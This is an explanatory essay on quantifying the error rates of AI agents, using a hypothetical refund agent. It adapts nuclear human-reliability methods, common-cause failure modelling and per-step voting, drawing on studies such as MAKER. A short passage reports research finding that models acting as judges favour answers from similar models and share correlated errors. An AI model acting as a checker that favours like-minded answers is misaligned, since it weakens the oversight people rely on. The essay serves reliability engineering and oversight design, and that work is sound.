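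The same sharing can hide a cell with a high error rate. If the agent wrongly pays 6 of 12 refunds where the parcel's recorded status is false, half of the trials have failed, but the model's estimate is 8 ÷ 112, or about 7 percent. With 600 errors in 1,200 trials, the estimate would be 46 percent. When cells differ a lot, the model should give the shared error rate less weight, but it needs a good number of cells to learn this. A shop would be wise to keep conditions known to mislead the agent out of the shared group, much as the SACADA analyst kept the worst conditions separate.

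### HIP-LLM

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI models. Its method, HIP-LLM, groups tasks into domains, such as coding, and divides each domain into subdomains. It shares information between subdomains of the same domain but treats domains as independent, so a model's failures at coding don't affect its estimate for legal work.

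HIP-LLM also deals with disagreement about the prior. Assessors give ranges for four numbers, which describe how reliable they expect the model to be in a domain, how similar they expect its subdomains to be, and how confident they are in each expectation. The method then calculates results for many combinations within those ranges and reports the lowest and highest. If the ranges are wide and there is little data, these two results will be far apart.

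The output can be the probability of success on the next task or on a series of future tasks. A high probability is much harder to establish for a series. In the simplest version, with one type of task and a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely, 100 successes in 100 trials give a probability of 101 ÷ 201, or about one half, that the next 100 tasks will all succeed.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on two sets of coding tasks and two of reading comprehension. They also ran a simulation with a known success rate of 58.6 percent. With between 100 and 1,000 simulated results per subdomain and the correct mix of tasks, HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 57.4 to 58.2 percent. A simple model that treated every subdomain separately gave 57.8 percent, so sharing information between subdomains did not clearly improve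 accuracy. This isn't surprising, because sharing should help most when a subdomain has only five or ten results, and every subdomain here had at least 100.

The method's assumptions are a bigger obstacle for agents. HIP-LLM requires separate tasks, each in a fresh session, and a perfect way of telling success from failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that agents' work breaks the first assumption when tasks depend on each other through memory or tool use, and that such work needs a fundamentally different kind of model. One workaround they mention is to treat a whole sequence of dependent steps as a single trial. The shop could therefore use HIP-LLM to compare success rates for different kinds of refund, provided each run starts afresh, but it would not get an error probability for each step.

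### The mix of requests

To calculate an overall rate from the cells' rates, the shop needs an operational profile, which is the mix of tasks and conditions the agent meets in use. The overall rate is the average of the cells' rates, weighted by how often each cell occurs in that profile.

The mix of tasks can matter more than the choice of statistical method. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues weighted their four sets of tasks by size, so reading comprehension made up 85 percent of the total. With those weights, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores average 81 percent. If users gave it 85 percent coding tasks instead, the same scores would average 54 percent. In the simulation, weighting by size also made the simple model's estimate slightly less accurate while narrowing its uncertainty range.

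Suppose 90 percent of the refund agent's requests are standard, with an error rate of 0.5 percent. Another 9 percent are partial refunds, with an error rate of 2 percent, and 1 percent involve a false parcel record, with an error rate of 40 percent. The overall error rate is about 1.0 percent. If a new courier raises the share with false records to 3 percent and standard requests fall to 88 percent, the overall rate rises to 1.8 percent, although the agent hasn't changed.

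Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest building the profile from usage logs by sorting requests into categories, counting them and updating the counts regularly. A shop can start with the refund requests its human staff handled. But customers may write differently to an agent, and some will look for requests it wrongly approves, so the old records may understate how common difficult cases will be.

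Even with the right mix, people may perform differently in tests than at work. Kim noticed that operators in training were sometimes careless about small tasks that didn't directly affect safety. Chang reports that early comparisons of simulator data with other sources, such as maintenance records, showed differences too large to ignore. Chang and Franklin therefore include a final step in which analysts adjust simulator rates for real events, where stress and crew makeup may differ. An agent's test results may need a similar adjustment if the simulated customers are unusually clear or the test records unusually tidy. To measure the difference, the shop could have people review a random sample of real refunds and compare the error rates with those from the tests, cell by cell.

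### How soon the rates expire

Swain and Guttmann's tables have stayed in use for more than forty years, partly because people change slowly, but the equipment people use changes faster. The NRC needed error data from fully digital control rooms to update IDHEAS-ECA, so it asked Idaho National Laboratory to review earlier studies. The HuREX analysts assume that a plant has the same procedures and controls as the simulator that supplied the data, and they say an analyst has to account for any difference.

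A new control room changes the displays and controls but keeps the same operator, much as a new harness keeps the same model. With an AI agent, the supplier may also replace the model, often within months.

Data runs short first for rare conditions. If a condition affects 1 percent of refunds, a shop that handles 1,000 refunds a day sees it ten times a day and needs 300 days to collect 3,000 opportunities. If the shop replaces the model every 180 days, it can never show from real use alone that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 for any condition that affects fewer than about 1 in 60 refunds. It would have to create the missing cases in tests, which again raises the question of whether tests resemble real use.

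### Carrying rates over to a new version

The shop could use the old version's error rate as the prior for the new one, but giving it too much weight would hide a real change. Suppose the old version made 5 errors in 10,000 policy checks, and the new one makes 5 in its first 1,000. Adding the counts gives an error rate of 0.09 percent, which hides most of an apparent tenfold increase. Counting the old results at a tenth of their number gives 0.28 percent, and the new results alone give 0.5 percent.

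The right discount depends on how much error rates usually change between versions. To measure this, the shop could run the same test requests on several past versions, use each version's error rates to predict the next version's, and check how far off the predictions were. Using the same requests keeps differences between requests from obscuring differences between versions. The shop should also compare each cell separately, because a new model could get better at arithmetic and worse at following the refund policy while its overall error rate stayed the same.

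A short history of stable rates would be weak evidence that the next upgrade will leave them stable. If five upgrades in a row left every important rate within a factor of two, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of a larger change at the next upgrade would still be 45 percent. This figure comes from the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/5), because five upgrades are too few for the 3 ÷ n shortcut. The bound also applies only if the past upgrades resemble the next one. A record of minor updates from one supplier is little guide to the effect of switching suppliers.

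When the change to the harness is small, it may be justified to carry over more of the old error rates. If the shop renames a field in the payment tool, the error rate for reading the refund policy probably stays the same, and a few hundred paired runs could reveal a large change. Reordering the agent's instructions could affect every step, so all of the old rates would need checking.

When a new version of the model arrives, the shop can keep its error definitions, its planted false records and most of its operational profile, and rerun the same tests that day.

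## BAHAMAS: a human error method applied to software

The closest precedent for applying human reliability analysis (HRA) to AI agents is the Bayesian and HRA-Aided Method for the Reliability Analysis of Software (BAHAMAS), which Idaho National Laboratory developed for conventional software in the digital safety systems of nuclear plants. BAHAMAS estimates the errors of the people who specified, wrote and tested a program, whereas an analyst would have to treat an AI agent as an operator that makes its own errors.

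Risk analysts wanted such a method because nuclear plants are replacing analogue controls with digital ones, and each new system leaves a gap in the plant's risk model. In 2011 there was still no consensus on how to quantify the reliability of digital systems, as the NRC explained in *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems of Nuclear Power Plants*. BAHAMAS is for software with little test data, such as software still in development.

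### From a developer's mistake to a failure

Idaho National Laboratory's online *Introduction* to the tool describes software failure as a chain of events. A developer's error leaves a defect in the program. Reviewers and testers remove some defects and miss others. A surviving defect does no harm until certain operating conditions activate it. For example, the programmer of the shop's payment tool might have assumed that every order uses a single currency. The payment tool would work until a customer who had paid partly in euros asked for a refund.

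BAHAMAS represents this chain as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The probabilities at the start of the chain come from THERP. In *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, Bao, Shorthill and colleagues (2022) divided software development into 35 tasks and looked for a suitable value for each in Swain and Guttmann's handbook. They gave "define the project purpose" an error probability of 0.0001, the value for a control room team with an hour to diagnose an abnormal event, because both tasks involve a new problem. They gave writing a software management plan 0.003, the value for leaving something out of a written document.

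THERP has no guidance on writing code, so the later version of BAHAMAS, described in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024), uses the handbook's default values. These are 0.003 for omitting something and 0.003 for doing something wrong, or 0.006 if both are possible.

The 2024 formulas use a task's error probability to calculate the probability of a software failure. For example, a coding task might have an error probability of 0.006. In records from past projects, about 53 percent of the defects found by code inspection were faults in the algorithm. The chance that such a defect survives review is e^(−4CR), where C is the share of recommended checks that reviewers carry out and R is the number of reviews. One complete review gives e^(−4), or 0.018. The chance that the task leaves an algorithm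 defect in the finished program is therefore 0.006 × 0.53 × 0.018, or about 0.00006. About 22 percent of algorithm defects stop the software from acting when it should, so the probability of that failure is about 0.000013.

A second complete review would divide the result by 55 again, which assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to spot a defect the first one missed as any other defect. Under THERP's high dependence, the second reviewer would miss at least half of the defects the first one missed. For one error probability, Bao and colleagues got similar results from a similar curve and from THERP's own treatment of checking. But according to the 2024 report, another curve might fit better, and the report's uncertainty ranges don't account for this.

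Bao and colleagues also ignored dependence between the development tasks, because THERP links each task only to the one before it, whereas a mistake in the requirements can affect work much later.

### The reactor trip case study

In *A Bayesian and HRA-Aided Method for the Novel Reliability Analysis of Software*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2021) tried an earlier version of BAHAMAS on a system that shuts down a reactor when sensor readings cross a limit. They modelled the system on the Korean APR-1400 design and studied the failure of a processor to send the shutdown signal when it should.

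They had no access to the code, so they started from experience with similar software. Other safety systems had responded to all 4,457 recorded demands without a failure. Shorthill and colleagues combined this record with a prior that peaked at 1 in 10,000, a value they took from an international safety standard. The result was an average failure probability of 0.000204 for typical safety software, with a 90 percent range from about 0.00002 to 0.0006. They then used THERP to compare the development of typical software with that of the reactor trip software:

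| Probability | Typical safety software | Reactor trip software |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the requirements | 0.000304 | 0.000162 |
| Error in software development | 0.00228 | 0.00221 |
| At least one fault in the program | 0.01285 | 0.01179 |
| Failure when needed | 0.000204 | 0.000187 |

The fault probabilities exceed the sums of the two errors because the network counts both errors separately for several parts of the processor. Shorthill and colleagues converted faults to failures by assuming that the failure probability is proportional to the fault probability. For typical software, the ratio of failure to fault probability is 0.000204 ÷ 0.01285, or 0.0159. Multiplying the fault probability of 0.01179 by this ratio gives a failure probability of 0.000187, or about one failure in 5,300 demands.

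THERP therefore changed the estimate by only 8 percent. The rest came from the operating record and the prior. If every THERP value in the table were ten times higher, the answer would hardly change, because the errors in the two columns would cancel out. This makes the 2021 version fairly robust to bad THERP values, but the case study therefore provides little evidence about whether those values suit programmers.

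### What could be validated

Some parts of BAHAMAS rest on data. The shares of different defect types come from about 5,100 defect records, and a developer can count reviews directly. It is much harder to check the main assumption, that analysts can predict a program's reliability by comparing the quality of its development with that of similar systems. Shorthill and colleagues wrote in 2021 that this assumption still needed verification and validation.

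*A novel approach for software reliability analysis* (2021), the journal version by Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, reports some agreement between the case study's results and values in the literature. This agreement is weak evidence because the calculation started from published experience with similar systems. A direct test would need about 16,000 demands without a failure just to show that the true probability is below 0.000187. The results also don't describe the real Korean reactor, since the public documents left out many details.

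The 2024 version doesn't tie its estimates to an operating record, so they depend more on the THERP values. These values look low for code. A default of 0.006 for a coding task implies that most programmers write flawless code, but testers found eight defects, including a missing check for division by zero, when they examined three modules of a sensor's software for ORCAS, a related Idaho method. ORCAS uses test data instead of THERP, and *Application of Orthogonal Defect Classification for Software Reliability Analysis* compares its estimate with the sensor's operating data. BAHAMAS would need a similar comparison with operating data.

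Another assumption raises the estimate. The 2021 case study used a ratio of 0.0159 to convert faults into failures. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Software Failure Modes* page, the current calculation instead gives every surviving defect an activation probability of 1. A bug that affects one refund in a million therefore counts as much as one that affects every refund. Nobody has shown that this overestimate cancels out the low error probabilities for code.

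The shop could use a method like BAHAMAS for its harness, which is ordinary software that people designed. It would not work for the model, because the model's behaviour comes mostly from training and a wrong refund usually can't be traced to a programmer's mistake. Idaho's researchers don't use BAHAMAS for machine learning either. For control systems that include machine learning, the 2024 report has a separate method that checks how closely each new input resembles the training data.

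### How far testing can go

An alternative to BAHAMAS is to test the software itself. The NRC has published research by Brookhaven and Idaho National Laboratories on statistical testing, which starts from the premise that reliability depends on how people use the software. Statistical testing works well for moderate reliability targets, but Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that it can't work for extremely low failure rates.

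A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3 ÷ n rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If testers know only that a program has run for a certain time without failing, they can give it roughly an even chance of running that long again. Littlewood and Strigini also asked whether other evidence, including evidence of good engineering practice, could make up for the limits of testing, and concluded that it helps, but not nearly enough. BAHAMAS relies on this kind of evidence, so their argument applies to it too.

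Most refund errors don't need to be this rare. But if the agent has access to the whole customer database, the shop may want the agent's chance of deleting it to be below 1 in 100 million per run. Showing this by testing would take 300 million runs without a deletion, all in realistic conditions.

Butler and Finelli argued that using redundant programs does not avoid the need for extensive testing. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion uses. But verifying that independence would take about as much testing as measuring the one-in-a-billion rate directly.

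### Twenty-seven programs for one job

John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without working together. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

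The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. If they had failed independently, each at its own rate, two or more would have failed together on about 130 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. A later analysis found that some of the programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

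Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained in 1985 why developing programs separately isn't enough to make their failures independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so programs tend to fail on the same ones even if their developers never communicate. The same applies to agents handling refunds. Suppose 90 percent of requests are so easy that no agent gets them wrong, and two separately built agents each get 20 percent of the others wrong. Each agent then has an error rate of 2 percent. If their errors were independent over all requests, both would be wrong on 0.04 percent of them. If their errors are independent only among the hard requests, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.4 percent, of all requests, which is ten times as many.

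### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly separate components fail for one shared reason. The simplest way to model it is the beta-factor model, which splits each component's failure probability Q into two parts. In a fraction β of its failures, all the components fail together. In the rest, the component fails alone. For two components, the chance that both fail is approximately

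βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

In the 2021 case study, Shorthill and colleagues set β at 0.05, a value from the literature for well-engineered safety systems. Common-cause failure therefore accounted for about 0.000009 of the processor's failure probability of 0.000187.

A year later, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) re-examined the same processors in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*. The system has eight of them, two in each of four divisions, all running identical software. They scored the processors on eight features, such as software diversity and input similarity. This gave a β of 0.429 for failures of all eight processors and 0.568 for failures of the two in one division, which share sensors. The remaining 0.3 percent of the failure probability was for a processor failing alone. The probability of all eight failing together rose almost ninefold, to 0.00008, although each processor's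 total failure probability stayed the same.

The higher β is more plausible for identical software, but it comes from an adapted hardware scoring table rather than from measurement. Shorthill and colleagues changed the table's weights and raised its upper limit because they expected identical programs to fail together. The table also gives some odd results, such as attributing 43 percent of the failure probability of the processors that vote on the shutdown signals to failing alone, even though they share all their inputs and software.

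Using different programs may not solve the problem. In *An Approach to Modeling Postulated Software Common Cause Failures* (2023), Shorthill, Bao and colleagues suggest that separate programs can share defects because their developers make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson's students had made the same mistakes in programs they wrote separately.

### Copies of a model checking each other

Suppose the refund agent misjudges the policy in 2 percent of cases. The shop adds a second copy of the same model, which decides each case separately, and pays only if both approve. For simplicity, assume that every misjudgement is a wrong approval. The table shows how many wrong payments the shop would make per 100,000 refunds, and what a third copy would add:

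| β | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 40 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 136 | 101 |
| 0.3 | 620 | 600 |
| 0.6 | 1,206 | 1,200 |

A single agent would make 2,000 wrong payments. With β at 0.05, the second copy prevents most of them, but the third prevents only 35 more. With β at 0.6, the third copy prevents almost no more. The number of wrong payments can't fall below β × 2,000, however many copies the shop adds. A majority vote among many samples has the same weakness, since it removes random slips but keeps errors that appear in most of the samples.

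The Princeton study of agent reliability allows a rough estimate of how often copies of one model fail together. Its most accurate agent on GAIA scored 79.2 percent for accuracy and 0.84 for consistency, which implies that two runs would both fail on about 16 percent of the questions. So when one run failed, another had about a 76 percent chance of failing too, compared with 21 percent if failures were independent. In the beta-factor model, that corresponds to a β of about 0.75, far above the usual 0.05. The estimate is for one agent answering questions from scratch. A copy that checks a finished answer might do better, or it might be swayed by that answer.

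A different model should make a better checker, but perhaps only slightly better. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

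In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved. Models acting as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves. If a company upgrades both its agent and its checker, each could therefore make fewer errors while the checker catches a smaller share of the agent's errors.

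The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't a β. The shop first needs to know how often the checker is wrong when the agent is, and then how often their wrong answers agree. If the two models calculate different wrong amounts, the shop can notice the mismatch. But a decision about whether to pay has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

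The shop can measure this dependence on its own requests. Suppose it runs the agent and the checker separately on 5,000 refunds with known correct decisions. Each gets 100 wrong, including 45 that both get wrong. If their errors were independent, they would share only about two. These invented figures give a β of about 0.44. The shop could compare several checkers this way before choosing one, and the most accurate might not be the best choice. A checker with 150 errors, only 15 of them shared with the agent, would let through a third as many wrong decisions, although it would also block more correct ones.

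Giving the checker different data may help more than using a different model. In the Idaho scoring table for software, similar inputs count as heavily against a system as a lack of diversity in the programs. If the order system wrongly lists a parcel as returned, two different models that rely on that record will probably both approve the refund. A checker that looks up the parcel in the courier's tracking data could catch the error, even if it is a copy of the same model.

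## A million-step puzzle: where per-step estimates worked

Copies of one model can check each other very effectively if most of the model's errors are random slips. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a model got one step of a puzzle wrong, calculated how many votes each step needed, and then completed all 1,048,575 steps without a mistake. Human reliability analysts hope to do something close to this for people's work.

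### One move per call

The puzzle, called the Towers of Hanoi, has three pegs, with a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum, and 20 disks need 1,048,575 moves. Earlier in 2025, researchers at Apple had found that leading models could reliably solve the puzzle only up to five or six disks.

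In MAKER, the system that Meyerson and colleagues built at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, the model makes only one move per call. Each call starts afresh with the rules, the previous move, the position of every disk and a simple strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model returns its move and the resulting position, and the harness passes both to the next call.

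Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle. They chose it to find out how long a model can follow a plan without making a mistake.

### Sampling steps to estimate the error rate

The strategy determines every move, so testers can work out the position before step 700,000, and the right answer to it, without having a model play the first 699,999 steps. Meyerson and colleagues could therefore test each model on a random sample of steps. Every sampled step started from a correct position, so they could estimate the hazard directly, without the effects of earlier errors.

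The error rates stayed about the same as the researchers added disks, although each disk doubled the length of the job. But the rates differed greatly between models. For some of the models that Meyerson and colleagues tested, the table shows the lead in votes needed for a 95 percent chance of a perfect 20-disk run, and the projected cost of that run.

| Model | Error rate per step | Lead needed | Projected cost |
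|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | none is enough | – |

The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 nano costs less per token (a short piece of text), but it would have cost twelve times as much overall because it needs many more votes. The projected cost for gpt-oss-20B was lower than for GPT-4.1 mini, but the researchers found its hosting service less dependable.

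In a sample of 10,000 steps, an error rate of 0.22 percent means about 22 errors, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly 0.14 to 0.33 percent. That is precise enough because a lead of three votes meets the target at any error rate up to about 0.36 percent. Without voting, the agent would probably have made a mistake within the first 315 steps.

### The voting formula

For each step, MAKER keeps calling the model until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Meyerson and colleagues calculate how often the right answer wins by assuming that each call is right with probability p, independently of the other calls, and that all wrong calls give the same answer.

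Suppose the right answer wins by k + j votes to j. That particular sequence of votes has a probability of p^(k+j) × (1 − p)^j. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The rival wins at the same point, and the probability of this sequence is p^j × (1 − p)^(k+j). The first probability is (p ÷ (1 − p))^k times the second, whatever j is and whatever order the votes came in. Every winning sequence has a mirror image like this, so the odds that the right answer wins are also (p ÷ (1 − p))^k to 1. As a probability, this is

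P(right) = 1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k]

For p = 0.99, the odds on a single call are 99 to 1. A lead of three votes raises them to 99³, or 970,299 to 1, which still allows about one wrong decision in a million steps. A lead of four raises them to about 96 million to 1. The chance of a perfect run is P(right) multiplied by itself once for each of the 1,048,575 steps:

| Lead (k) | Perfect run if p = 0.99 | Perfect run if p = 0.9978 (GPT-4.1 mini) |
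|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 34% | 98.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 99.998% |

At p = 0.99, raising the required lead k by one vote allows a job about 99 times as long for the same chance of success. Each step also needs few votes when the model is usually right. The average is about k ÷ (2p − 1), or just over three for GPT-4.1 mini.

Assuming a single rival is cautious, because wrong votes do less harm when they are split among several answers. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves a similar result for a fixed number of votes and several rivals. At every step, the right answer has to be more likely than each rival by some minimum margin, but it doesn't need more than half of the probability.

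### What happened in the full run

In the full run, MAKER also discarded suspicious answers, including overly long ones, before counting votes. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones, so Meyerson and colleagues set a limit of 750 tokens. In one long answer, the model misread which moves were legal and then kept contradicting itself until it ran out of tokens.

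The other sign was a badly formatted answer. A program had tried to repair these answers in the sampling tests, but in the full run the harness discarded them and called the model again. This hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent, there should have been only one or two such steps in the whole puzzle, but there were many more with a generous length limit and the repair program.

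With these checks and a lead of three votes, GPT-4.1 mini got every step right. One perfect run is weak support for a predicted success rate of 98.9 percent, because a system that succeeds only half the time could easily produce one too. The vote counts are better evidence, because the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the first three votes, as the formula predicts.

Step 10,241 was an exception and took 18 votes. In many of the calls, the model misread which end of a list was the top of a peg and tried to move disk 13 instead of disk 2. It wrote down the resulting position in two different ways, which MAKER treated as two rival answers. To finish three votes ahead of both, the right answer must have had between 8 and 10 of the 18 votes. If MAKER had compared only the moves, the wrong move would have had about as many votes as the right one. The model was wrong about half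 the time on this step, compared with an average of once in several hundred.

### One kind of action

A single error rate described the puzzle well because nearly all of its steps were about equally difficult. A job with several kinds of action could have the same average error rate but a very different chance of success. Suppose 1 percent of the million steps had an error rate of 10 percent and the rest had a rate of 0.12 percent. The average would still be 0.22 percent, but with a lead of three votes, about 14 of the harder steps would go wrong, and a perfect run would be almost impossible. A lead of six would raise the chance of success to about 98 percent. For the refund agent, the shop would therefore need a separate sample and k for each kind of step.

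### A known strategy

If the strategy isn't fixed, a step can have several good answers. One call might search for an order by email address and another by order number, and the votes would split even though neither is wrong. Testers would also find it harder to sample steps from the middle of a job, because the situations the agent meets there depend on its earlier choices.

Voting on each step can't fix a bad plan either. If the shop's instructions give the wrong refund window, the agent will consistently apply it. Cognizant's own summary, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes MAKER as a way to carry out a known plan and leaves planning and idea generation to future work.

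Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which the model divides the task itself. It splits a multiplication into two simpler problems, splits those again, and uses voting to choose the divisions as well as the answers. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers. The extension is promising, though multiplication still has one right answer.

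### A short, fresh context

The last call in the puzzle is no longer than the first, so there is no reason to expect the model to get worse as the job goes on. That no longer holds if the model has to write many moves in one response. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models the algorithm for a 10-disk puzzle and asked them for a series of moves. Accuracy fell as the series got longer, in a pattern consistent with small random errors building up.

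The decline can also be sudden. Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (2026), asked more than a hundred model variants to count repeated symbols. The models counted exactly up to some limit, then jumped to round numbers that were often far from the correct count. Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 symbols. An engineer who tested it only on shorter lists would have estimated an error rate near zero and wrongly predicted success at any length. Errors can also stay in the context and cause more errors.

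Longer calls also make voting much more expensive, because two answers match only if they agree on every move. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, asking GPT-4.1 mini for 1,000 moves per call would make the whole job about six times as expensive, even if its error rate per move stayed the same. Asking for 10,000 moves per call would make it more than two billion times as expensive.

To use fresh contexts, the shop would have to decide what information to give the agent at each step. Three short lists completely describe a Hanoi position, but a refund step may depend on something the customer mentioned five messages earlier. If the harness leaves that out, every copy of the agent will lack it.

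### An answer that software can check

The harness could count votes by comparing answers exactly, and testers could count errors by comparing answers with the known solution. These comparisons would work for a refund amount but not for an email to the customer, because two good emails almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing. The shop would then have to measure the judge's errors too.

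The vote must also come before the action. The shop can collect several proposed payments, choose one and send it. If each copy of the agent can use the payment tool directly, a vote among three copies may issue three refunds.

### When most samples give the same wrong answer

The most serious problem arises when the model usually gives the same wrong answer to a particular step. The voting formula then favours the wrong answer, and more votes make the result worse:

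| Chance that one call is right | Lead of 1 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 23% | 2% |

A low average error rate doesn't rule out steps that a model always gets wrong. GPT-4.1 mini's average of 0.22 percent could have come from about 2,300 steps that it always got wrong and a million that it always got right. Running the same sample of steps twice helps to detect this, because steps that always fail would fail both times. Meyerson and colleagues did this with 10,000 steps and found none that failed twice.

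This test can still miss a small number of bad steps. With about 22 errors in the first pass, finding no repeats shows only that an error's chance of recurring is probably below 13 percent. If 5 percent of the model's errors recurred on every attempt, the full puzzle would have contained about 115 steps that voting could not fix. The full run ruled this out, but only for this puzzle.

In less mechanical tasks, repeated errors are common. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to predict how individuals would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99 percent of people, and using five runs instead of one made no clear difference to errors for the worst-predicted group. In a coding experiment, *Audit the Scaffold* (2026) found one group of tasks that no worker failed and another that every worker failed. The workers' vote was wrong 41.8 percent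 of the time, no better than the average worker.

Even broad agreement among a model's attempts may be weak evidence that the answer to a hard problem is right. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) looked at 9,218 problems on which the model Qwen3-4B gave inconsistent answers. On 72 percent of them, at least half of its eight attempts agreed, but the shared answer was right only 69 percent of the time.

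### A less regular puzzle

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the one-move method on Checkers Jumping, in which a row of n red pieces and a row of n blue pieces must swap places. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so 12 pieces a side need only 168. As in the Hanoi experiment, each call received the strategy and the current position. OpenAI's o4-mini got most moves right almost every time, but with 12 pieces a side it got a few of them wrong more than half the time.

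Voting on each move therefore stopped working after far fewer steps than in the Towers of Hanoi. Pushkin and Abbé's own method, LEAD, did better:

| Method (o4-mini) | Solved, 11 a side | Solved, 12 a side | Tokens per attempt, 12 a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% | 0.4 million |
| Voting with a lead of 3 | 76% | 16% | 1.3 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 5.6 million |

LEAD first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if all the answers agree. If they don't, it prompts the model for series of eight moves, starting from both the current position and the previous one. It discards any series that contradicts the moves already made, then chooses the next move by vote among the rest. This helps because a model that fails when a hard move comes first may get it right as part of a longer series. But LEAD runs this check only when the initial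 answers differ. For the 17-piece puzzle, GPT-5.2's initial answers so often agreed on a wrong move that Pushkin and Abbé increased the number of answers from 17 to 70.

Different models had trouble with different moves, so voting among a mix of models might work better on this puzzle. It may not help on other tasks, since *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

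Format checks are a simpler remedy that might have worked for some of the hard moves. In those Pushkin and Abbé examined, the models mostly chose the right move but lost or added a piece when copying a long row of identical ones. MAKER's format check for the Towers of Hanoi rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Pushkin and Abbé left such checks out of their voting test and doubt that they would catch every repeated error, but counting the pieces would have caught these copying errors. The shop could likewise reject any proposed refund that exceeds what the customer paid, even if every copy of the agent votes for it.

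## How one agent error raises the chance of the next

In the million-step puzzle, each call began with a fresh context and a position that had already won a vote, so one mistake had little chance to cause another. Most agents instead keep their earlier work in context and act on files and records they have already changed. This may help explain why Rahman and colleagues found mistakes so much more common after a wrong step than after a correct one, but part of the difference probably comes from hard tasks and the way annotators labelled the runs.

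### The TRAVERSE labels

The 2,518 runs in the study come from three kinds of work. In 1,851 runs, averaging 33 steps, an agent carried out tasks in a computer terminal, which Rahman and colleagues call computer use. In 565 runs, averaging 28 steps, it fixed problems in real software projects, and in 102, averaging 10 steps, it analysed biological data. The researchers released their labels as TRAVERSE, a benchmark for testing whether AI models can find the first mistake in a run.

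Two annotators looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled their disagreements. Their agreement scores (0.77 and 0.73) cover only that first mistake, but the error rates below also depend on the labels of all later steps. For software and computer use, the researchers took those labels from two existing datasets, then checked and standardised them. The rates exclude the science runs because the researchers didn't label every step of them.

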